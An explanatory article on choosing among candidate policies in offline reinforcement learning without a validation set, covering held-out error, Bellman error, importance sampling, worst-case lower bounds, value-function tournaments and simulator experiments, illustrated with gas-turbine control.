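# Choosing a policy without a validation set in offline reinforcement learning, and why results must hold across random seeds

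## Why a fixed dataset gives no validation score for a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. The program usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it must learn only from a fixed set of records of past decisions. Engineers use the offline approach where experiments are dangerous or expensive, for example in power generation, driving and medicine. Training usually produces many policies, and someone has to choose which one to deploy. In most other machine learning, people make that choice using a score on held-out data, but offline reinforcement learning has no equally dependable score.

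### The supervised recipe

In supervised learning, a model learns from example pairs to predict an answer from an input. Suppose a power company wants to forecast a gas turbine's fuel consumption over the next minute from its current sensor readings. Its engineers split the records into a training set, a validation set and a test set for a final check. After each pass through the training set, they measure the model's error on the validation set. At first the error falls on both sets. Later the model starts to memorise noise in the training records, and the validation error rises while the training error keeps falling. The engineers then stop training and keep the version with the lowest validation error. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) presents this procedure, called early stopping, as perhaps the easiest remedy for overfitting. The engineers can also use the validation error to compare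 network sizes, learning rates and whole algorithms.

Held-out validation works here because the forecast does not affect the data. The turbine burns the same amount of fuel whatever the model predicts, so the held-out records resemble the data the model will meet in service. Each record also contains the true consumption, so the engineers can check any prediction against it. The average error over a few thousand records therefore directly estimates the model's error in service, and this estimate is equally valid for every model they might test.

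### A turbine controller learned from logs

Now suppose the company wants a controller for the turbine instead of a forecast. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) gives turbine control as a good example of the offline setting, because the dynamics are complex and noisy and the engineers have one batch of data and no permission to collect more. The batch can be very large, since plants often log turbine data at sub-second intervals, and much of that data goes unused (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Researchers can use a public simulator, the Industrial Benchmark, in place of such plants. According to *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017), its task is meant to resemble the search for good valve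 settings on a gas turbine, or good blade angles and rotor speeds on a wind turbine.

At each time step the controller reads the state, which here means the load that the operator demands, the current control settings, and recent measurements of wear and fuel use. It then chooses an action, an adjustment to the settings. (The Industrial Benchmark has three of them, which *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017) lists as velocity, gain and shift.) The plant moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that falls as fuel consumption and fatigue rise. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with a discount factor γ, at most 1, that gives later rewards less weight:

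R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's true value is its expected return, meaning its average return over the plant's randomness. A value function, Q(s, a), predicts the return if the controller takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on.

Each row of the log holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced these rows, in this case a mixture of the old controller and the operators who sometimes overrode it. The simplest offline method, behaviour cloning, ignores the rewards and trains a network to copy the logged action in each state. Its success depends heavily on how good the old controller was, as Fujimoto and Gu (2021) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Other methods use the rewards to look for better actions, usually with a penalty for straying from the logged ones.

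A training run starts from random weights and draws the data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes both, and a checkpoint is the policy at one point in the run. Engineers train with several settings and seeds and save checkpoints from each run to build a candidate set. Offline policy selection means choosing one policy from this set using only logged data.

### What breaks

If the engineers held out a fifth of the log and proceeded as before, they would still have no validation score for a new policy, because the old controller produced the held-out rows too. If that controller never opened the fuel valve beyond 60% at high load, a candidate that opens it to 70% will soon reach temperatures and wear levels that appear in neither the training nor the held-out rows, however the engineers split the log. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as answering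 "what if" questions and names distributional shift as the fundamental difficulty, meaning that the policy learns on one distribution of states and operates on another, which its own actions help to create.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its rest position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this fault because the human demonstrator always moved. Cowling measured the policies' errors over different numbers of future steps, which partly explains why the ranking by error reversed the ranking by success, but not why the arm failed to start.

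The log also doesn't record what would have happened under other actions. Suppose that in one row the old controller opened the valve by one point and earned a reward of −4, while a candidate policy would have opened it by three points. The row contains neither the reward for three points nor the state that would have followed, so the engineers can't use it to score the candidate's action. They can estimate that action's value with a learned value function, but the estimate is an extrapolation. Fujimoto and Gu explain that the network misjudges actions missing from the data, and training then favours the actions whose value it overestimates. These estimates also serve as targets for other estimates, so an error can propagate through learning, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains. The value function is least reliable where the new policy departs from the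 old one, and any improvement has to come from those departures.

Finally, small errors compound over an episode. For example, in a simplified plant with one valve, the state x is the valve's deviation from its ideal position, in degrees. Each action adds to x, and each step then earns a reward of −|x|, with no discounting. The old controller held the valve at its ideal position, so every logged row has state 0 and action 0. Candidate A adds 0.1 degrees in every state. Candidate B adds 0.3 − x degrees, which moves the valve to 0.3 in one step and keeps it there.

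| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out actions | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Return over 5 steps | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Return over 100 steps | −505 | −30 |
| Deviation after 100 steps | 10 degrees | 0.3 degrees |

A's deviation after t steps is 0.1t, so its loss over 100 steps is the sum of 0.1t from 1 to 100, which is 505. Over 200 steps A loses 2,010 and B loses 60, so doubling the episode length doubles B's loss and roughly quadruples A's. Yet A's validation error is a third of B's. Validation error can't reveal A's larger loss because every held-out row is at x = 0, and the candidates differ in how they respond to a deviation.

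*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in a driving simulator, where two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. The paper explains that uncorrelated steering noise may only make the car oscillate around its path, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. Validation loss can also fall without the success rate rising. *RACE* (2026), a proposal for scoring robot checkpoints, observes that this happens when a policy stops making a deviation it would have recovered from anyway.

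### Substitute scores

Three kinds of score are used in place of a validation score. Held-out prediction error measures how far a candidate policy's actions are from the logged ones. Bellman error measures the difference between a value function's prediction for the current state and the reward plus its expected prediction for the next state. Off-policy evaluation uses data from another policy to estimate a candidate's expected return. One widely used version, fitted Q evaluation, learns a value function for the candidate by repeated regression on the logged data.

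Prediction error does give some information about a policy's performance. *RvS* (2021), a study of offline methods that reduce the problem to supervised learning, tested this on three datasets from a simulated kitchen, using 80% of each for training. Validation error correlated with performance on all three, but the strength of the correlation varied so much that the study rejects validation loss as a reliable guide to tuning. One likely reason is that the loss is an average. In driving data, an average over mostly uneventful examples can hide poor behaviour in the rare dangerous ones, according to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

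Bellman error looks more promising because it is zero for the correct value function, but the squared error measured on held-out data can be lower for a wrong function. Suppose an adjustment earns nothing itself and leads with equal chance to a good state, worth 10, or a bad state, worth 0. The correct values are then 5 for the adjustment, 10 for the good state and 0 for the bad state. On each logged row for the adjustment, the correct function predicts 5 but the next state is worth 10 or 0, so the squared error is 25. It makes no error on the row that follows. A wrong function with values 5, 7.5 and 2.5 is off by 2.5 on both rows, for a total squared error of 12.5, half that of the correct function.

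van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the general formula. The expected squared one-step error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target (the reward plus the predicted value of the next state), and this variance generally differs from one candidate to another. An unbiased estimate without the variance term generally requires two independent outcomes from the same state and action. A turbine log almost never has them, because the plant does not return to exactly the same state. The engineers can fit a further regression to estimate the Bellman error, but then they have to tune that regression too.

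Off-policy evaluation is the closest equivalent to supervised validation. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study aimed at healthcare, describes how to split the log, train candidates on one part, estimate each candidate's value on the other, and rank them. The difficulty is in estimating those values. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, divide the methods into two groups. Importance sampling reweights logged episodes by how likely the candidate would have been to produce them. It is unbiased, but its variance grows exponentially with episode length, which confines it to short problems. Fitted Q evaluation and its relatives avoid that variance but have settings of their own, such as the network architecture and learning rate. Liu and colleagues raise the question of how to tune these. *On Instrumental Variable Regression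 for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes tuning evaluation methods on a held-out tenth of the data, but warns that this does not guarantee accuracy, because the logged states differ from those the new policy would reach.

### Settings, seed and stopping point

The turbine engineers have to choose a combination of settings, a seed and a checkpoint. With twenty combinations, five seeds and fifty checkpoints per run, they have 5,000 candidate policies for one turbine.

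Settings include the algorithm, the network size, the learning rate and the penalty for departing from the log. Settings that worked in one run are some guide to what will work in another, so a learning rate that worked well on a similar turbine is a reasonable first guess. But if seed 7 gave a good policy on last year's log, that is no reason to expect it to do so on this year's, and an engineer who trains once has drawn a policy at random. The stopping point is an intermediate case, because the engineers can fix the number of training steps in advance, but the right number may depend on the data, the settings and the seed.

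Studies do not always treat the three separately. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) treated the stopping point as another setting, including eight training lengths in the grid alongside network size and learning rate. They trained 256 policies per task, and they do not list the seed as a setting. In practice, according to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), standard offline algorithms often run for a fixed number of updates and output the last policy without any validation.

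More training on a fixed log can make a policy worse. *NFQ2.0* (2025) reports three offline runs that used the same 134 logged episodes from a real cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The runs differed only in their random choices. All three reached good performance after about 64 to 80 updates, but two had clearly deteriorated before update 400. The experimenters could see this because they ran the policy on the machine after every fourth update. They concluded that the process could not be run entirely without such tests, especially on a new system. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a decline occurs.

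A benchmark with a simulator hides these problems because the researcher can run every checkpoint for as many episodes as necessary, see the true return, and adjust the settings until the curve looks good. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues observe in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) that most offline reinforcement learning papers report the best settings found this way. One of their examples is Conservative Q-learning, a well-known offline algorithm, whose developers tuned the step size using the policy's performance in the environment. Paine and colleagues had already objected in 2020 that this practice breaks the offline assumption. From such results, the turbine engineers can learn how good the best candidate can be, but not whether anyone could have found it from the log.

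Fujimoto and Gu note that a developer with access to the environment who dislikes the current policy can return to an earlier checkpoint or continue training, whereas offline, the evaluation happens once, on the policy that goes into service. Swazinna and colleagues go further in their 2022 comparison, saying that training has to stop at "some random point", so they report a low percentile of late-stage policies instead of the average that others report.

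### What exactly is missing

The engineers can set aside rows to tune a model that predicts the next state or imitates the old controller, because those are supervised problems. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points this out and adds that no equivalent of an evaluation dataset exists for the policy itself. Van der Laan and colleagues make the same distinction for value functions, whose estimation errors nobody can evaluate directly on held-out transitions. The engineers lack a score that they can compute from held-out rows and that tracks the true value of any candidate policy, without requiring assumptions they cannot check or more data than they could ever collect. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

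Researchers disagree about how far the substitutes fall short in practice. In 2020, Swazinna and colleagues wrote that one cannot hope to select policies much better than randomly, and they cited a 2011 study to support the claim that reliable techniques are lacking. The same year, Paine and colleagues called offline selection "within reach" after fitted Q evaluation helped them pick policies close to the best in the set. Their evidence comes from simulated tasks, and their ranking of policies worked best for algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour.

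## What can be proved about choosing policies from logged data

Researchers have proved that no selection method can be reliable on every possible task without an enormous log, but that much smaller logs are enough if the data and the candidate set meet certain conditions. Importance sampling shows why the log must be so large when those conditions are not assumed.

### Importance sampling

The weight that importance sampling gives to a logged episode is a product of probability ratios, one for each step:

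w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / b(a_H|s_H)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the candidate takes action a in state s, b(a|s) is the corresponding probability for the behaviour policy, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The engineers multiply each episode's return by its weight and average the results. They need no model of the plant, because its transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. They need to know b, and the old controller must sometimes have taken each action the candidate would take.

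Suppose the controller has only two actions, the logging policy chose between them by tossing a fair coin, and the candidate policy is deterministic. A logged episode of H steps gets a weight of 2^H if every action in it matches the candidate's choice, and zero otherwise. The probability of a match is 1/1,024 for 10 steps and 1/1,048,576 for 20. The estimate is correct on average because the weight is the inverse of this probability, so a matching 10-step episode gets a weight of 1,024.

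An estimate from a single log can still be far off. If the candidate always earns a return of 1 and the log holds 1,000 episodes of 10 steps, there is a 38% chance that no episode matches the candidate's actions, which gives an estimate of 0. One match gives 1.024 and two give 2.048. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the engineers would need about 100,000 episodes of 10 steps or 100 million episodes of 20 steps, and 20 steps last only a few seconds in a plant that logs several rows per second.

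Evaluating a candidate takes less logged data when it resembles the old controller. If the old controller takes the candidate's action 90% of the time, 12% of 20-step episodes match the candidate at every step, but only about one 100-step episode in 38,000 does.

Two well-known variants of importance sampling are meant to reduce its variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions up to that step, since later actions cannot have affected it. Stationary importance sampling replaces the product of per-step ratios with a single ratio of how often the two policies visit a state and take a given action there. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that neither variant always has lower variance than the plain method when episodes have finite length. It also derived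 conditions under which their variance grows only polynomially with episode length while the plain method's grows exponentially.

### Why selection is no easier than evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved at the AAMAS conference in 2026 that selecting a policy is, in the worst case, as hard as evaluating one, even though selection only requires finding the best candidate and not its exact value. They call a selection method (ε, δ)-sound if its regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and an evaluation method (ε, δ)-sound if its estimate is within ε of the true value with at least that probability.

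A good evaluator is enough for selection. Suppose the engineers estimate every candidate's value to within ε/2 and choose the candidate with the highest estimate. At worst, the best candidate's estimate is ε/2 too low and the chosen candidate's is ε/2 too high, so the regret is at most ε. All the estimates have to be this accurate at once, but that takes little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 8.5 for the 5,000 turbine policies.

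The harder step is to show that a good selector is also enough for evaluation. Suppose someone has such a selector and wants to know a target policy's value, which lies between 0 and 100. They add an imaginary start state with two actions. One gives a known reward r and ends the episode, and the other gives no reward and starts the plant as usual. They then have the selector choose between a cash policy, which takes r, and a plant policy, which starts the plant and follows the target policy. They can still use the existing log because they invented the extra state and can write as many rows for it as they like.

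If the selector returns the cash policy, the target's value is at most r plus the permitted regret. If it returns the plant policy, the value is at least r minus the permitted regret. Suppose the true value is 62 and the permitted regret is 1:

- With r = 50, the selector returns the plant policy, so the search continues between 50 and 100.
- With r = 75, it returns the cash policy, which leaves 50 to 75.
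- With r = 62.5, the candidates differ by only 0.5 and either answer is acceptable. Both answers leave an interval that contains the true value or lies within 1 of it.

After seven queries the interval is 0.78 wide, and its midpoint is within 1.4 of the true value. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. So if a selector needed much less data than evaluation, it could be used to build an evaluator that also needed much less, which is impossible. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that every lower bound for evaluation also applies to selection, with small adjustments.

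*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves one such lower bound using a chain of H states that works like a combination lock. In each state, only the action that the behaviour policy takes least often leads to the next state, and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. With A actions, the least frequent one has probability at most 1/A, so a logged episode gets through the whole chain with probability at most 1/A^H. The only reward comes at the end, where it is 1 with probability either 1/2 or 1/2 − 2ε. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of the final reward, and each observation takes at least A^H episodes on average.

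After the adjustment for the extra start state, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues obtain a lower bound for selection on the order of

A^(H−1) / ε²

episodes, where A is the number of actions in each state, H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the permitted regret. The bound leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes more than 2H states. With two actions, 20 steps and a permitted regret of 0.1, it comes to about 52 million episodes, before constants. It applies to any selection method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and to any behaviour policy, because for each one there is a chain that defeats it.

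Xiao and colleagues studied the related problem of learning a near-optimal policy from a log, and found that the exponent is the smaller of H and S − 1, where S is the number of states. In a plant with two actions and five states, the exponential factor is therefore at most 2⁴ = 16, however long the episode, because any reachable state is at most four moves away. The amount of data needed grows exponentially only when both the episode length and the number of states grow, and it does so even if a nearly optimal policy collected the data. A learner that can choose each experiment based on earlier results needs only a polynomial number of them.

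Selection can still be easy in particular cases. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues point out that if all the candidates have the same value, any choice is sound, even if nobody knows that value. Selection can also be easy when the candidates differ slightly. Suppose two turbine controllers behave identically except at idle, where one burns less fuel and both leave the plant in the same state. The engineers can then choose the more economical one using only the data logged at idle, without knowing how well either controller performs at full load.

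### Coverage

Stronger guarantees need assumptions about the plant, the data or the candidates, and the most common is coverage. At each step of an episode, a candidate and the behaviour policy each have some probability of being in a given state and taking a given action. The coverage constant C is the largest ratio of the candidate's probability to the behaviour policy's, over all steps, states, actions and candidates. If a candidate spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 2% of the log, C is at least 10. If a candidate opens the valve to 70% at high load and the old controller never did, C is infinite. In the combination lock with two actions and 20 steps, C is at least a million, so assuming C is small excludes that example.

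Fitted Q evaluation can work with a moderate amount of data if the data cover all the candidate policies well and the class of functions is suitable. Each round of regression fits a new value function to the reward plus the previous function's prediction for the next state. The usual assumption, called completeness, is that the class contains the exact result of every such update. Supervised learning usually requires only that the class contain the correct function. A larger network does not necessarily help, because adding a single function to the class can break completeness.

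Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that this weaker requirement is not enough, even with good coverage. In their construction there are only two candidate value functions, one of them is always correct, and C is at most 16. Any algorithm still needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) logged rows to find a good policy. A plant with twenty sensors, each with ten possible readings, has 10²⁰ states, so S^(1/3) is about 4.6 million.

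This construction is difficult because it includes rows from states that no policy could reach, and those rows create misleading correlations. A turbine log has no such rows, since every row comes from real operation. But Foster and colleagues also proved a version for data that real policies produced, in which the required number of rows grows either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the effective length of the episode. To avoid this growth, a method must assume either more coverage or more about the value functions.

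### Selecting by Bellman error

Many offline algorithms produce a value function along with each policy. In the simplest case, the policy just takes the action with the highest predicted value. The engineers could then choose the value function with the smallest Bellman error and deploy its policy. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues show that the regret of this procedure is at most

2H √( C (ε_sub + ε_est) )

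Here ε_sub is the smallest mean squared Bellman error of any candidate, and ε_est is the additional error from estimating these quantities from data. C must now cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates. Its square root converts an average error over the log into one over the states a policy would visit. The factor H adds up the errors over the episode, and the factor 2 appears because the proof does this once for the chosen policy and once for the optimal one.

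For example, suppose episodes have 20 steps, rewards are between 0 and 1, and C is 4. If the candidate set contains a perfect value function and ε_est is 0.0001, the bound is 0.8 out of a maximum return of 20. If the best candidate instead has a Bellman error of 0.01, the bound is about 8. More data reduces only ε_est, so it cannot bring the bound below 8 for this candidate set.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues give an example in which the method rejects an optimal policy. One candidate is the optimal value function multiplied by 100, and the other is the optimal value function plus random noise. Multiplying every value by 100 doesn't change which action has the highest value, so the first candidate's policy is optimal. But its Bellman error is very large. On a row with a reward of 1, its prediction differs by 99 from the reward plus its own expected next prediction. The noisy candidate has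 a much smaller error, so the method chooses it, even with infinite data, although the noise may have changed some of its actions. If the set also contained the optimal value function, the method would eventually find it. In practice, the engineers usually cannot tell whether a candidate is close to it.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues propose Identifiable BE Selection, which trains a separate regression for each candidate to predict its one-step errors from the state and action. The regression's targets are fixed numbers in the log, so this is an ordinary supervised problem. The advantage is that engineers can use held-out data to tune the regression, including the size of its network.

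In the earlier example with the good and bad states, the squared one-step error favoured the wrong function, but adding the regression gives the right ranking. The correct function's errors on the adjustment are +5 and −5, which average 0, so the regression predicts 0 and the estimated Bellman error is 0. The wrong function is always off by 2.5 in one direction in the good state and by 2.5 in the other direction in the bad state. The regression can predict these errors, so the estimated Bellman error is 6.25.

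Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues nevertheless consider off-policy evaluation more robust in theory, because it does not require a near-optimal value function among the candidates. In their tests on Atari games, however, neither approach consistently beat random selection.

### Tournaments between value functions

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) introduced Batch Value-Function Tournament, a method for choosing between value functions without a separate regression model. It compares the candidates in pairs and uses each pair to decide which logged rows to average together.

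For a pair of functions f and g, the method rounds their predictions to a fixed number of levels and groups rows that have the same rounded value from f and the same rounded value from g. Within each group, it averages the reward plus f's discounted prediction for the next state, and compares this average with f's value for the group. The size of the differences is f's loss against g. A turbine log may never contain the same state twice, but thousands of its rows can share a pair of rounded values, so the random variation in the next state averages out.

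Each function's score is its worst loss against any opponent, and the function with the lowest score wins. Apart from rounding and sampling errors, the optimal value function has zero loss against every opponent, because its value for a group equals the average of what follows. Every wrong function is compared with the optimal one, using groups fine enough to reveal its errors. Comparisons between two wrong functions can give meaningless results, but they cannot raise the optimal function's score or remove a wrong function's loss against it.

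With 100 levels, a pair of functions creates at most 10,000 groups, however many states the plant has. The required amount of data therefore doesn't depend on the number of states. It does grow as 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted regret multiplies it by 16. One factor of 1/ε² comes from the number of groups and the other from sampling error. The proven data requirement also grows with the eighth power of the effective episode length, 1/(1 − γ).

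The method also needs much stronger coverage than fitted Q evaluation. Every action must have a reasonable probability in every state, and no transition may lead with high probability to a state that is rare in the log. In a deterministic plant, each transition has only one possible next state, which must make up at least 1/C of the log, where C is now the constant in this stronger condition. There can therefore be at most C such states. A plant with continuous sensor readings could meet this condition only if its transitions were noisy. Xie and Jiang also constructed a very simple task with standard coverage in which their method fails, although the gaps in its data are contrived.

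The number of levels is also a setting, and Zhang and Jiang (2021) choose it automatically in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the levels are too fine, every row forms its own group and the loss becomes the misleading squared one-step error. If they are too coarse, rounding errors dominate. Both problems usually increase the loss, so Zhang and Jiang try several resolutions and keep the one with the lowest loss. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so the 5,000 turbine policies would need about 25 million.

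Zhang and Jiang also adapted the tournament to a fixed policy, which gives one way to tune an evaluation method offline. The candidates are different estimates of that policy's value function, for example from fitted Q evaluation with different network sizes, and the tournament selects the estimate that fits the data best. They proved a guarantee for this version under the same strong coverage assumption.

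LSTD-Tournament, a 2025 method by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, removes the groups. It multiplies a candidate's one-step error on each row by the prediction of some candidate in the set and averages the products over the log. For the correct function, this average is zero in expectation, whichever candidate supplies the multiplier. A candidate's score is its largest absolute average across all multipliers. The method does not square the errors, so their random part cancels out. In the example with the good and bad states, if half the rows are adjustments and a quarter come from each of the two states, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one scores 6.25.

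The data requirement of LSTD-Tournament grows as 1/ε², so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 4 instead of 16. Its coverage condition requires that a 2 × 2 matrix, computed from each pair of candidates that includes the correct one, be invertible. The guarantee weakens as the matrix gets closer to having no inverse. Van der Laan and colleagues observe that this can happen when two candidates are almost proportional to each other, which is likely if they come from similar settings.

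The October 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues changes the multiplier to the difference between two candidates. The ideal multiplier would be the candidate's error, meaning its difference from the correct function, because it gives most weight to the rows where the candidate is most wrong. Nobody knows this error, but if one of the other candidates is correct, the difference between the two equals the error. The method compares each candidate with every other one, so it doesn't need to know which is correct.

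Van der Laan and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, which stops a very bad opponent from spoiling the score of a good candidate. This allows them to prove a guarantee even when no candidate is correct. With high probability, the error of the chosen function is at most

(error of the best candidate) + (2/κ) × (Bellman error of the best candidate) + (a term that shrinks as 1/√n)

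where n is the number of held-out rows and both errors are root mean squares over the log. The constant κ measures how well the log suits the target policy. It can remain large even when two candidates are almost identical, which is an advantage over the matrix condition. If the log comes from the target policy itself, κ is at least 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that minimum would multiply the Bellman error by 200. If the log comes from a different policy, κ may be zero, and the guarantee then disappears. This can happen when two candidates disagree more in the states that follow than in the logged ones, so that the terms in the average cancel out.

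A second version removes the condition on κ by weighting each row by how much more often the target policy would visit it. The engineers have to estimate these weights, and the paper provides another tournament for choosing between the estimates. Errors in the weights carry over into the choice of value function.

These tournaments choose the best value estimate for one target policy, so an engineer choosing between policies has to run a tournament for each policy and then compare the winning estimates. Van der Laan and colleagues fitted 60 estimates per policy in one of their benchmarks. At that rate, 5,000 turbine policies would require 300,000 fits. In that benchmark, the average error in the estimated policy value was about 60% of the gap between the best and the worst policy, both for their method and for LSTD-Tournament. Errors that large could easily change the ranking of the policies,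 unless they all went in the same direction.

### What worst-case proofs leave open

The exponential lower bound shows that for every behaviour policy there is some task on which selection fails without a huge log, but not how common such tasks are. In the combination lock, one wrong action destroys all further reward, and what happens in one state gives no information about the next. On a turbine, a slightly different valve position usually changes fuel consumption only slightly, so each logged row is informative about similar positions, and the controller can correct many mistakes a moment later. The proof does not assume such regularities, and a selection method that exploits them may need far less data.

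The conditions in the positive results are sufficient but not always necessary. Xie and Jiang describe a simple case, in which the log comes from the policy of interest, where their tournament works even though its coverage condition does not hold. The engineers also cannot calculate C from the log alone, since it depends on where a new policy would take the plant. The amounts of data that the guarantees require are often far too large to predict how much a plant would need. With γ = 0.99, the eighth power of the effective episode length is 10¹⁶, which is more rows than a plant could realistically record.

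Only experiments can show how well selection works on ordinary tasks, and their results depend on where the data came from. Xiao and colleagues found that the promising results on the usual benchmarks almost always came from datasets collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider this unrealistic and warn that it favours algorithms that exploit such data. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of good performance on a turbine whose old controller was mediocre.

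## Simulator experiments on picking the best policy from logs

A simulator lets researchers check a selection method against the candidates' true performance. They choose a policy using only logged data, as the turbine engineers would have to, and then run every candidate in the simulator. In some experiments the ranking from the log nearly matched the true ranking, and in others it was little better than chance. Much of this variation probably comes from how well the log covered the candidates and how much the candidates differed from one another.

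### How the experiments work

Researchers train many candidate policies on a log from a simulated task and score each one with a selection method. They then compare the scores with the policies' true values, measured in the simulator. Paine and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes, while Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) used at least 1,000 in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*.

Rank correlation measures how well the scores reproduce the true order of the candidates. Spearman's version is

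ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's rank by score and its rank by true value. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's version takes every pair of candidates and subtracts the share in the wrong order from the share in the right order.

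Normalised top-1 regret measures the cost of the final choice:

(value of the best candidate − value of the chosen one) / (value of the best candidate − value of the worst)

It is 0 if the method chooses the best candidate and 1 if it chooses the worst. For example, suppose the engineers have five turbine controllers:

| Controller | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 85 |
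| C | 70 | 65 |
| D | 60 | 40 |
| E | 20 | 50 |

The estimates swap A with B and D with E. Four controllers are each one rank off, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Eight of the ten pairs are in the right order, so Kendall's correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The engineers would choose B, which is 10 points worse than A. The set spans 70 points, so the normalised regret is 10/70, or about 0.14.

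A high rank correlation does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose a method ranks 100 policies correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. Spearman's correlation is still 0.94, but the engineers deploy the worst policy and the normalised regret is 1. Many studies therefore report both rank correlation and regret. They often add top-k regret, which compares the best candidate with the best of the k highest-scoring ones. This is the relevant measure if the engineers can try k policies on the plant before choosing one.

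### Fitted Q evaluation

Most of these experiments include fitted Q evaluation as a selection method. Its inputs are the log, a candidate policy π, and a type of function, usually a neural network, that can represent the candidate's value function. It works in rounds:

1. Start with a value function Q₀ that is zero everywhere.
2. For each logged row (s, a, r, s′), compute a target: the logged reward r plus γQₖ(s′, π(s′)), the current prediction for the next state if the candidate chooses the next action.
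3. Fit a new function Qₖ₊₁ that predicts these targets from s and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Average the final function's predictions over the starting states in the log, with the candidate choosing the first action. This average is the candidate's estimated return.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of hospital records, writes steps 2 and 3 as one equation:

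Qₖ₊₁ = arg min over f of E[(r + γQₖ(s′, π(s′)) − f(s, a))²]

After one round, the function predicts the next reward, after two rounds the total of the next two, and so on. Paine and colleagues use a common variant that adjusts the network slightly after each small batch of rows instead of completing a regression in every round.

Fitted Q evaluation can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose a turbine log contains two start-ups and rewards are not discounted. In one, the old controller warmed the turbine slowly (reward −1) and then kept a valve closed (reward 2). In the other, it warmed the turbine quickly (reward −3) and then opened the valve (reward 5). The candidate policy warms the turbine slowly and then opens the valve. Neither episode matches it at both steps, so importance sampling gives both a weight of zero. In its first round, fitted Q evaluation estimates that opening the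 valve on a warm turbine is worth 5. In its second, it estimates that a slow warm-up followed by the candidate's next action is worth −1 + 5 = 4. This estimate is correct if both warm-ups leave the turbine in the same state.

If no row showed the valve open on a warm turbine, the second round would instead build on an extrapolated value.

The engineers also have to repeat the procedure for every candidate. With 20 rounds each, the 5,000 turbine policies would need 100,000 regressions. Tang and Wiens note in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can take more computation than training the policies.

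### Early successes

Paine and colleagues used ten simulated tasks, including picking up a block with a robot arm and steering a humanoid along a corridor using camera images. Of their 256 candidate policies per task, 64 came from behaviour cloning and 128 from critic regularized regression, which copies logged actions but favours those with high estimated values. The other 64 came from D4PG, which looks for the actions with the highest estimated values and has no penalty for actions that differ from those in the log.

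For the two algorithms that copy logged actions, fitted Q evaluation gave a rank correlation above 0.9 on most tasks. The best of the five top-scoring policies was often almost as good as the best in the set. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation was quite low, which also made the ranking across all three algorithms less accurate. The value functions that the algorithms learned during training were less reliable than fitted Q evaluation. Nearly all of them overestimated the true return, and on the humanoid tasks they ranked D4PG's policies as the best when those policies were actually the worst. Fitted Q evaluation reduced this overestimation but did not remove it.

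Some applied work still uses the score that takes less compute. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, follows Paine and colleagues' workflow but ranks its policies by the average value that the training algorithm's own network predicts.

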